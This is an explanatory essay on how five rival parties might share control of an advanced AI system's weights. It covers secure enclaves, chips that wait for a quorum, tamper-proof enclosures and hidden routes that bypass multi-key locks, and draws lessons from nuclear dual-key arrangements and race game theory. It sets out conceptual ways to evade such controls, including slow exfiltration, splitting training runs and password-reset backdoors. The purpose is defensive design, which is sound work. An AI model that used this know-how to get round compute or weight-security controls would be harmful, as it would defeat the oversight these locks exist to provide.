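A to E could instead keep the weights in readable form, but only in a place they guard together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a place might need. SL5, or Security Level 5, means security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft is meant to counter attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and budgets of up to $1 billion.

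The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed programs. The outgoing connection would be deliberately slow. If the weights filled a terabyte and the connection carried one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to send them out, which would give the guards time to notice. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks.

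The draft also applies dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, especially those that involve the most capable models or the keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must have the highest of five clearance levels. The draft recommends enforcing the rule with a split cryptographic key or an approval process that needs several people. Two cleared people must also be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times.

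Thiergart and colleagues wrote these rules for a single AI company worried about spies and disloyal staff. If both people work for A, their manager can order them to copy the weights. A to E would want the second person to come from another party, with a key that A can't replace. A might object that B's representative would be well placed to spy on A's technology. B might worry that A's engineers understand the building much better than B's representative does.

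This first draft is meant to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Its requirements go beyond what current AI chips can do. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to keep other software out of their memory, and manufacturers don't claim to protect such chips against physical attack. This gap in physical security is serious for B to E because A has the chips in its own building.

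### Chips that wait for a quorum

A more ambitious proposal would build the joint lock into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first in a series of reports on this approach. A second processor, called a guarantee processor, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and enforce the chip's rules. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. The reports also discuss how approvers might update the rules.

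The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so that only certain other protected chips could read them. A would own the machine and supply its electricity, but it would never have a readable copy of the weights. The processor could also block a large training run until several states had approved it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for checking approvals of proposed changes to the chip's rules. It ignores signatures from unknown signers, counts each authorised signer only once and accepts the new software when the number of valid signatures reaches k. A to E could use this simple counting rule in place of a threshold signature.

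If the keys lock only large training runs, the chips also need to detect when a run is large. Otherwise A could split a large run into pieces that each look small. Petrie and Aarne propose that every guarantee processor keep a list of the chips that contributed to its data and the number of operations each performed, and send this list along with any data. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total might count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, but the list gives the correct 3,000.

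A could still save a half-trained model and feed it back in later as if it were new data. The chips might therefore accept large amounts of outside data only after an inspection or a delay of a few months. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations and each restart took three months, reaching 10^27 this way would take about two and a half years.

This would take far less computing power than encrypted computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast connections between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. But the weights are readable inside the enclosure, so their security depends entirely on it.

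The enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh would change its electrical properties, and sensors would detect the change. The chip could then erase its secret keys, which would protect the weights. It could also destroy itself, for example by discharging capacitors through its own circuits, so that nobody could use it without the lock. A battery would keep the sensors working if A cut the power.

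### Who makes the lock?

If A's country makes the guarantee processors, B to E may suspect that it has built in secret access for itself. Open designs help, because outsiders can inspect them, but a factory might secretly make something different from the design. Intelligence agencies' record makes this worry reasonable. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

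Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and would shut down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the chip without trusting the other bloc's processor. The blocs could also each build an enclosure and put one inside the other, so an intruder would have to defeat both. A country in neither bloc could trust the result as long as it believed the two blocs wouldn't conspire. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable if, for example, it raised the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

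But requiring two processors to agree is a 2-of-2 rule, so a bloc that had hidden a fault in its own processor could make it disagree on purpose and stop every chip that contained that processor. Petrie and Aarne also consider three processors with majority voting. One faulty processor couldn't stop the chip then, though two dishonest makers could control it.

Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processors, because bloc 1 might hide a flaw in the processors it made for bloc 2's chips that let it restrict those chips later.

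The parties would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, on-site representatives of each major bloc, and machines that can't switch to a different design without an international official's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Factories would send processors to test centres at random, and customers would get a random selection of finished devices, so a cheat couldn't easily steer altered ones to a laboratory or buyer of their choice.

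Inspectors would examine a small random sample of the finished devices much more closely, taking detailed images and checking that the tamper response worked. If someone has altered n devices and inspectors test a proportion p of all devices, the probability that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If they test one in every 1,000 devices and 1,000 devices have been altered, the probability is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

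| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance when testing 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99.99% |

These figures assume that the inspectors recognise every altered device they test. If they recognised only half, the 63% would fall to 39%.

Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training than at preventing theft. A country training a large model in secret would need thousands of altered chips, and inspectors would probably find one. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model's weights. The sample would almost certainly miss that device, so A to E would have to rely on the earlier factory checks, the random deliveries and later inspections of chips in use.

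### What engineers have built

Much of this was still a proposal when the three reports appeared in April 2025. Engineers had built a prototype that measured a chip's power consumption to help identify what it was doing, but they had not yet combined a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure into a finished AI chip. Nvidia was offering an early version of confidential computing, which protects data during use, but it didn't yet work across several servers.

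Secure enclosures existed for smaller devices that store cryptographic keys. Four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, though somebody had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are harder to enclose, because a single chip may give off 1,200 watts of heat and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure's walls.

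By one estimate, chips with the lock built in would take about 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding the lock to existing machines might be quicker, and could be done by replacing the network card, which already handles the data that passes between servers. But an added part is easier to remove than a built-in one, so it would need its own enclosure.

In the meantime, A to E could combine existing methods. They could divide the storage key, put people from several parties in the building, limit the outgoing connection and use whatever protection their chips offer. If A were determined, it might still get the weights out, but it would have to defeat several defences without anyone noticing, and it couldn't later call the theft a misunderstanding.

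### A quorum with one owner

A lock can also fail because the five keys aren't really separate. Suppose A to E each keep their key in an online account, and A's IT department runs the account that resets forgotten passwords. If A can use three keys by resetting passwords, it can start the system alone. The other four may not realise this, because every normal launch still needs three parties.

A hardware security module can hide the same weakness. The module is a protected device that stores a key and uses it only under certain conditions. A to E might put the whole signing key in one module and program it to sign after three approvals. Porechna calls this practical because the module can produce an ordinary signature while the approval rule stays the same. But anyone who gains control of the module can sign without any approvals, so Porechna doesn't count the arrangement as protection against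 a single signer.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to look for such problems. Designers list every way the action could happen, including through updates, recovery procedures and emergency overrides. For each one, they write down who would have to cooperate, counting people or machines under the same control as one. The real number of independent keys is the size of the smallest group that can bring about the action.

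For A to E, the list might look like this:

| Way to start the system | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Turn the keys as intended | Any three of the five |
| Reset three keys through the recovery account | A |
| Replace the security module's software | A and the module's manufacturer |

A can open this 3-of-5 lock alone. If the parties close the recovery account, two can still open it together, and one of the two is a manufacturer that nobody meant to give a key. The parties could fix this by requiring three of the five to sign any new software for the module.

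Wu and colleagues at the security company Havenlon applied the method to a design for one of the company's own protocols. The normal procedure required five separately controlled parts to cooperate, but three were enough if they could replace a certificate. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its method can't guarantee that designers will find every hidden route, but it does make them look beyond the normal launch procedure, where the keys are most likely to work as promised.

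Wu and colleagues also separate the power to carry out an action from the power to control the official record of it. If A keeps the only log of launches, it might start the system secretly and erase the entry. So B to E should each receive their own copy of the log as it is written, from a device that A can't alter.

They should also test the lock by trying to break it. Aarne and Petrie propose rewarding outside groups, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to compromise the production of protected chips. B to E could likewise ask A's own engineers to try to start a harmless test system with fewer than three keys. If the engineers succeeded, everyone would know that the lock could be opened without three keys. Failure would not prove the lock secure, because the engineers might have missed a way to open it or chosen not to reveal one.

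## What happened when states shared control of weapons

Nobody is publicly known to have run an advanced AI system behind a lock like the one A to E want, but states have shared control of weapons or tried to. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over international ownership of atomic energy. From 1958 Britain and the United States each held a key to missiles in eastern England. In the 1960s NATO considered a fleet of missile ships that several countries would crew and control together. From 1993 to 1995 the United Nations and NATO both had to approve air strikes in Bosnia.

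### One owner for the world's uranium

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government knew this would not last. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson had to work out how the world might control the technology. It passed most of the work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The board's leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

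The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises their alternative. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and other fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon.

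This was a lock on the early steps, as if A to E had locked chips and training runs, leaving nothing to launch. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the arrangement collapsed. A government could still seize the plant on its own territory. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history for the US Congress, reports that the consultants expected it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, if necessary by going to war.

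President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch as negotiator. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept most of the plan but thought that a year's warning, or perhaps only three months', was too little protection. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Baruch added it. The plan he presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto.

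### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch's side expected that any country that cheated would probably be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and the Soviet Union could use its veto in the UN Security Council to block the punishment. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any weakening of the veto.

As Wu explains, the United States had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, because it would not let an international council order American troops into action without American consent. This put it in an awkward position when it asked the Soviet Union to give up the same protection in atomic matters.

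Moscow could also guess how majority votes would go. Ten of the commission's twelve members eventually backed the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Under majority rule, the United States could usually have won with the votes of friendly states, and the Soviet Union's own vote would not have let it block action as a key would.

Yet the veto may not have been worth fighting over. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a country that built bombs was the threat of war. Countries didn't need the Council's permission to defend themselves, and one of Baruch's own memoranda cited the article of the UN Charter that protects this right. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body make some decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed an opportunity by not finding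 out which cases the Soviets meant. The two sides might have agreed to majority votes on inspections even if they never agreed on punishment.

### Who disarms first

The order of the steps was harder to settle. The United States would hand over its information and factories in stages, and keep its bombs until the safeguards were working. The first stage would be a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information before the United States had given up much, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process without losing much.

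Gromyko reversed the order, putting disarmament before detailed arrangements for control. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, he proposed that governments outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy.

Each government proposed an order of steps in which the other took the early risk. If a deal on American terms had collapsed after a year, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium. If a deal on Soviet terms had collapsed then, the United States would have had no bombs, while the Soviet Union would have given only a promise.

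Both sides had reasons for this beyond greed. Millions of American soldiers were going home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so the bomb was becoming the main American defence in Europe. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Soviet officials never got a date for the destruction of American bombs, and the United States tested its bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened.

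The Soviet position on inspection shifted, at least in public. At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee that no inspection could guarantee peace and security, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried that his proposals looked weak because they left out international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he asked Stalin to add permanent inspection bodies and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

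Better drafting probably would not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either. According to the Department of Energy, the American negotiators disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted at the end of December 1946, which showed that the plan would fail in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

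### What the leader thought it could afford

American stubbornness came partly from a bad forecast. In 1944 two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Later American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years. It had one four years after the first American test. Wu suggests that the longer estimates encouraged the United States to think it could get international control on its own terms.

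If A had the best AI laboratory of the five, it could easily make the same mistake, and with less time to correct it, since leads in AI may last only months. Like the United States, A would also have to agree with the others on the order of steps. The other four might ask it to hand over its weights before they opened their data centres to inspectors, and A might insist that the inspections come first. Small, matched steps would reduce what either side could lose at once, but some disclosures, such as the location of a Soviet mine, can't easily be split into steps.

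*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this episode to AI, suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, fits that view. But Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, and Stalin might have rejected a modest plan too. They also point out that this is only one case. It is better evidence about which questions divide rivals than about whether they can ever agree.

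### Two keys to a missile in England

Allies found it easier to share weapons. From 1958 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. The British and American governments had agreed to decide jointly whether to launch them. An RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and a US Air Force officer's key armed the nuclear warhead.

Britain did not want the Americans to start a nuclear war from its territory without asking, and American law did not let the president simply give warheads to an ally. A 2-of-2 rule, which required both governments to approve a launch, addressed both concerns, at least on paper.

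The two keys did different jobs. The missile could not launch without the British key. It could in principle have taken off without the American key, but its warhead would not have exploded. A to E could divide a system in the same way, with one party controlling the machines and another the weights, which would give each a veto without any cryptography.

The missiles stood on British bases among British personnel, and little but good faith would have stopped them from taking the American officer's key by force. The American government knew this, and memoranda from the time suggest that President Eisenhower was fairly comfortable with it because he wanted European allies to have control in practice while the United States kept formal possession. Some of the people who set up the two-key system therefore saw it more as a way to satisfy the law than as the firm safeguard it appeared to be.

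Shared control of the Thors came closest to a test during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. RAF crews brought almost all of the missiles to readiness, but neither government asked to fire, so nobody learned what would have happened if only one had wanted to.

Washington was more nervous about the Jupiter missiles it shared with Italy and Turkey under similar dual keys. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed the American custodians not to let anyone fire the missiles without the president's specific authorisation. If the missiles came under attack and somebody tried to fire them anyway, the custodians were to destroy or disable them. The order suggests that Washington did not fully trust the second key.

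### A code that somebody else keeps

Aircraft worried American officials even more than missiles. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. Agnew later recalled seeing fighter-bombers with German markings ready to take off with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single young American sentry with a rifle. The United States legally had custody of the bombs, but the sentry could not have done much to stop the pilots from taking off.

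Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were already working on a remedy, and they showed Congress a prototype in 1961. The device, called a permissive action link (PAL), is a lock in or on the weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early ones took codes of three or four digits, while some later ones use 12 digits and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

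A PAL prevents people at the base from using a weapon without a code, however many of them agree to use it. A higher authority keeps the code until it wants the weapon used. People often confuse a PAL with the two-person rule, which two officers can satisfy by agreeing with each other, even if their government has forbidden them to act. But one person who has the whole code might be able to open a simple PAL alone. The two safeguards can be combined, and one early lock let two people each hold half of the code.

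A PAL therefore suits an arrangement where someone has authority over the key holders. If A kept the code for the five parties' system, A could stop the others from using it, but they couldn't stop A. The parties would need to divide the code among themselves, as they would any other secret key.

With PALs in place, the United States could spread its weapons more widely in Europe without losing control of them. It still keeps an estimated 125 to 130 nuclear bombs there. American personnel guard the bombs and hold the codes, while several host countries provide aircraft and pilots to deliver some of them in a war. A host can refuse to fly, and the United States can refuse to release the code, so each can veto those missions. The locks made the American veto much harder to bypass than it had been with the Thors.

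Even so, the codes depended on the people who managed them. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert who had been a Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for those missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that crews might not get the real code in an emergency. The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code to enable a missile, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Blair was right, the lock protected almost nothing for years, because the people it was supposed to restrain worried more about a failed launch than an unauthorized one.

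Ukraine is the clearest example of a state physically holding weapons it didn't control. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and command system needed to use it. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. Lacking the codes was only one reason, and given enough time its engineers might have found a way around them. A PAL mainly delays unauthorized use, which is enough against a rogue crew but might not be if A had the five parties' machines in its building for several years.

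Offers of lock technology to other countries had mixed results. In 1971 the United States offered it to the Soviet Union, presumably because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Decades later, Pakistan was wary of American locks because it feared they would contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable Pakistani weapons. B to E would have much the same worry about any lock that A made.

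### A fleet that several countries would control

At the end of 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force for NATO. Under the plan that developed over the next few years, NATO members would jointly own about 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. Each ship would have a crew from at least three countries.

The Americans hoped to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb by giving it a share in nuclear decisions, and to discourage more national arsenals like those of Britain and France. Many West Germans doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Hamburg, and some influence over the missiles might have reassured them.

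The mixed crews were themselves a safeguard, because no government could order its own sailors to take the missiles home when Germans, Italians and Americans were all running the same ship. The US Navy tried the idea on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, from 1964 to 1965. Sailors from seven countries served together reasonably well, though the ship carried no nuclear missiles.

Agreeing on who could fire the missiles was much harder. The main American proposals required the consent of the United States and each of the other principal members. This reassured people who feared giving Germany control of the missiles, but it did little for Germans who feared that the Americans would hesitate. If the United States refused to fire its own missiles, it would presumably refuse to fire the shared ones too. Some supporters hoped that a more united Europe might one day control the force without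 an American veto, and opponents feared the same outcome.

The force would also have put only a small part of the American arsenal under shared control. The partners could have fired its 200 missiles only with the president's agreement, but he could have fired far more missiles outside the force without asking them, so their veto would have restrained the United States very little. A to E could face the same problem, because a key to the joint system is worth much less to E if A also has a better system of its own.

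France, which was building its own nuclear force, refused to take part in the plan. Britain was unenthusiastic and in 1964 proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, that relied more on national units. The Soviet Union objected to anything that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, and the dispute held up talks on a treaty to stop their spread. Some members of the US Congress also had doubts. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the plan was gradually dropped.

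NATO instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, a committee in which members discuss nuclear policy and how they might use the weapons. Members gained information and some influence over plans, but no new key. This seems to have been enough for West Germany. Some parties who ask for a key may really want to know what the others intend, and if consultation satisfies them, it is easier and safer than sharing a key. But NATO's members already depended on American protection, and a rival of A's might not accept a committee seat instead of a key.

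### Two organisations with a key to one air force

By 1993, Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded several towns in Bosnia, trapping large numbers of civilians. The Security Council declared six of these towns "safe areas", with lightly armed UN peacekeepers inside them, and in June it authorised member states to support the peacekeepers with air power. In August, the UN and NATO, which had the aircraft, agreed on an arrangement that became known as the dual key, under which NATO could bomb only if both organisations approved.

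Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, held the UN key at first. In early 1994 he delegated decisions on close air support (attacks to protect peacekeepers under fire) to his special representative, Yasushi Akashi. NATO's members had to reach a consensus before its commanders could act.

The UN mainly feared for its peacekeepers, whom the Serbs could easily attack or capture. UN officials also worried that bombing would make the UN a party to the war and stop aid deliveries. NATO, and the American government in particular, feared that empty threats would ruin the alliance's credibility. The Americans had no ground troops in Bosnia, whereas Britain and France had thousands.

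The arrangement was slow from the start. In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for air support. Approval took hours, and no aircraft attacked. NATO carried out a few small strikes over the following months. When its aircraft bombed the Udbina airfield in November, the UN allowed them to hit the runway but not the planes parked beside it.

In May 1995 the UN agreed to strikes on ammunition stores near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. In response, the Serbs seized several hundred peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets, and the bombing stopped. Because the 2-of-2 rule required both key holders to approve strikes, the Serbs had to coerce only one of them, the UN. UN commanders became even more reluctant to ask for air power.

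The Serbs attacked Srebrenica in early July. The Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support several times, but UN officers higher up turned down or did not pass on some of the requests. On the evening of 10 July, a request reached General Bernard Janvier, who commanded all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, and he put off a decision until the morning. NATO aircraft took off early on 11 July and waited over the Adriatic while confusion over the Dutch request held up approval. Late that morning they had to return to Italy to refuel. Akashi approved the request at about midday, and NATO aircraft dropped two bombs that afternoon. The Serbs then threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners. The Dutch defence minister asked the UN to call off further bombing, and Akashi did so.

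The town fell that day. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. International courts have since found that the killings were genocide.

Later in July Boutros-Ghali took the UN key from the civilian side and gave it to Janvier. On 28 August a mortar attack killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so a British general, Rupert Smith, held the key. He turned it, the NATO commander turned his, and a large bombing campaign began on 30 August. It lasted about two weeks, with a pause, and the warring parties agreed on peace terms in November.

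### Was the dual key to blame?

Many American officials thought the dual key worked badly. Richard Holbrooke, who led the peace negotiations, regarded it as a disaster because it let UN officials block or delay strikes that NATO was ready to carry out. The delays at Bihać and Srebrenica support his view, as does the speed with which two military commanders acted in August, once strikes no longer needed a civilian official's approval.

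Others put most of the blame on the governments behind the keys. Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during the war, published a report on Srebrenica as Secretary-General in 1999. It harshly criticized the UN's own errors, including its reluctance to use air power, but it also described how little the member states had been willing to risk. In 1993, UN commanders had asked for about 34,000 more troops to protect the safe areas, but the Security Council chose a plan with 7,600.

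This second explanation accounts for more of what happened. The August bombing also required both keys, but one key had a new holder. Western governments had also agreed in London in July to defend the remaining safe areas more forcefully, a stronger ground force had arrived near Sarajevo, and British peacekeepers had just left Goražde, where the Serbs might have taken them hostage. Several governments with exposed soldiers belonged to NATO, which acted by consensus, so Britain or France could have blocked strikes even without the UN key.

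The dual key still did harm of its own. It added steps when minutes mattered, let officials in each organisation blame the other, and gave the Serbs a weak key holder to threaten. A government that did not want to act could also let the UN refuse and avoid blame, whereas with a single key somebody would have had to refuse publicly.

In Bosnia, requiring both keys made inaction the default. That is sensible if the danger comes from the action itself, but much less so if the keys control a response to somebody else's attack, because waiting then helps the attacker. If A to E wanted to use their system against another dangerous AI, they would need to agree beforehand on who could approve that, how fast, and what would happen if one of them did not answer. They should also ask whether an outsider could coerce one of the key holders by threatening its staff, power supply or market.

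### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Warheads are hard to copy. If British officers had seized a Thor, the Americans would have noticed it was gone, and Britain would have gained one missile. If A copies the weights, nothing goes missing. A PAL also stays with its weapon when the weapon is moved, but weights can be copied without their lock. Chips are more like warheads because they are physical objects that people can count, so the nuclear cases are more informative about locks on chips than about locks on weights.

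Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than advances in AI. More warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and nobody can yet see a similar point for AI. So a nuclear power with enough weapons might accept a freeze, but an AI developer may always have reason to want a better model.

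Some differences from 1946 could make agreement easier now. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than they had then, and that their interests were less completely opposed. Many countries also use AI for ordinary purposes already, so they would stand to gain more than protection from a shared system.

The comparison is also limited because most of these arrangements were not between rivals. Britain and the United States were already allies when they shared the Thors, the Multilateral Force was a plan for members of one alliance, and in Bosnia several of the same governments sat in both organisations. Only the Baruch Plan was meant to bind open rivals, and they never adopted it, so nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have let foreign officials run a plant on its soil after losing a vote, or whether the United States would have handed over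 its last bomb.

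## Why competitors may refuse to share control

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. A party may refuse to share control because it wants joint control but fears that the others will cheat, or because it wants to win whatever the others do. Reassurance helps only in the first case, so the rivals should find out which case applies before they spend years on locks and inspections.

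### Fear of cheats and the wish to win

Take two of the five, A and D. Each can hold back, which means starting nothing outside the shared arrangement, or race, which means building its own system as fast as it can. The scores below are invented, and T stands for what a racer gains against a rival that holds back:

| | D holds back | D races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 each | A gets 0, D gets T |
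| A races | A gets T, D gets 0 | 2 each |

Suppose T is 3, and A thinks D will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing if p is 2/3 or more. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

If T is 6, racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p, which is always two points more than holding back. A should therefore race even if it is certain that D won't. D reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race no matter how much they trust each other.

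Whether T is above or below 4 determines which game they are in. The 2/3 threshold depends on the exact scores, and would rise to 80% if T were 3.5.

Trust is harder to achieve among five competitors. Suppose T is 3 but a single racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. A then needs a two-thirds chance that all four of the others will hold back. If they decide independently, A has to be about 90% confident that each one will. If A is only two-thirds confident in each, the chance that all four hold back is about 20%.

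A prisoner's dilemma offers more hope of cooperation if D can see what A does before choosing. With T at 6, A does better to hold back if this raises the chance that D will hold back by at least 50 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but reply that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its supporters may overestimate the prize. They conclude that racing isn't in a party's own interest.

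Repeating the game can also help. If D would respond to a single betrayal by racing in every later round, A should hold back as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But there may not be another round if the winner of an AI race no longer needs its rivals.

### Making restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same kind of table for AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identify five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. One is trust, and each of the other four changes a score in the table. With T at 3, one point is enough to make a difference:

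| Factor | Change in the scores | What might cause it for A to E |
|---|---|---|
| More to gain together | Joint restraint rises from 4 to 5 | They agree on how to share the profits |
| Less to lose by being cheated | Holding back against a racer rises from 0 to 1 | A cheat has to compensate the others |
| Less to gain by cheating | T falls from 3 to 2 | Customers avoid systems that nobody else has approved |
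| More to lose from an open race | Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 | Accidents become more likely when everyone hurries |

Any one of these changes lowers the trust that A needs from 2/3 to 1/2. In a prisoner's dilemma, a small change may have no effect. If a fine reduces T from 6 to 5, A should still race, but if it reduces T to 3, the rivals are back in the assurance game.

Askell and colleagues also think that trust tends to be self-reinforcing. If A visibly trusts D more, D has reason to trust A more, and if one becomes suspicious, the other has reason to become suspicious too. They admit that real cooperation is more complicated than the table shows. A company can cut its safety work slightly, or cut it without realising how much harm this will do, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken the agreement.

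### Why a future winner's promise is hard to believe

Suppose A and D agree to share the benefits of their system, but A will soon be strong enough to keep nearly all the benefits for itself. D then faces a commitment problem, because A will later gain by breaking its promise and both know it.

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. One reason he gave is that a state expecting to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can prevent agreement even if neither side is hiding anything.

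Suppose the system would earn $100 billion a year for ten years, and A and D are equally strong today. If they split now and compete, each expects $400 billion, because they waste $200 billion of the $1 trillion total on the contest. If they stay together, A will pull ahead after a year and be able to hold D to $10 billion a year. Even if A gave D all the income from the first year, D would get only $190 billion over the ten years, so D does better to leave now.

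A and D would both do better if A paid D $45 billion a year throughout, since D would get $450 billion in total and A would get $550 billion. But once A had pulled ahead, it could save $35 billion a year by breaking the agreement.

Unlike a promise, a shared launch key makes a developer need its rivals even after it has pulled ahead, because it cannot run its system without them. But the developer has to hand over that control before it becomes strong enough to refuse. The best time is probably when nobody knows who will lead, because each party might then be protecting itself. Once one developer is clearly ahead, its rivals have the most to gain from a key to its system, and it is least willing to share one. Developers that are behind will readily agree to share keys to an advanced system they haven't built.

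A also faces a problem if it tries to prove its good faith by showing D its weights or training methods, because D becomes a stronger competitor and cannot credibly promise to forget what it has seen. Fearon noted a similar difficulty with territory that strengthens whoever holds it. A would therefore do better to give D one share of a divided key, which lets D help block the system without being able to run it.

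Askell and colleagues cite a pledge that OpenAI made in 2018, long before anyone was close to building AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved its help, and the pledge gave rivals no key with which to enforce it.

### A model of the race

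Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how much safety competitors would sacrifice to finish first. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.

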